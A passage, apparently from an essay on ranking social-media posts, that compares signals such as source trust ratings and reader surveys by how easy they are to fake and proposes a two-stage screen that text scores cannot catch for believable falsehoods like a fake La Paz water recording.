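| Trust ratings of sources | High if the platform invites the raters, but people can buy or rent trusted sites | Low | Little for sources already rated | High, since people distrust unfamiliar names |
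| A source's record | Months of work, or the price of an existing account | Low | Months for a new source | High |
| Values chosen by readers | Low for markers that many values share | Moderate | Almost none | Low, with the same exception as text scores |

A platform could screen posts with text scores, which are fast but easy to fake, and then survey readers, which is slower but harder to fake. A post with a good text score might get a trial of 5,000 views, and go further only if randomly chosen readers with different political views approved of it. An unknown author would get the same trial as a national newspaper. The platform would have to limit how many trials each producer gets, or producers could flood it with posts written to pass the text score.

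This would catch posts that a model rates highly and people don't, but it would miss a false story that people on every side find believable. For example, someone would have to call the water company to find out that the recording about La Paz's water supply was fake.
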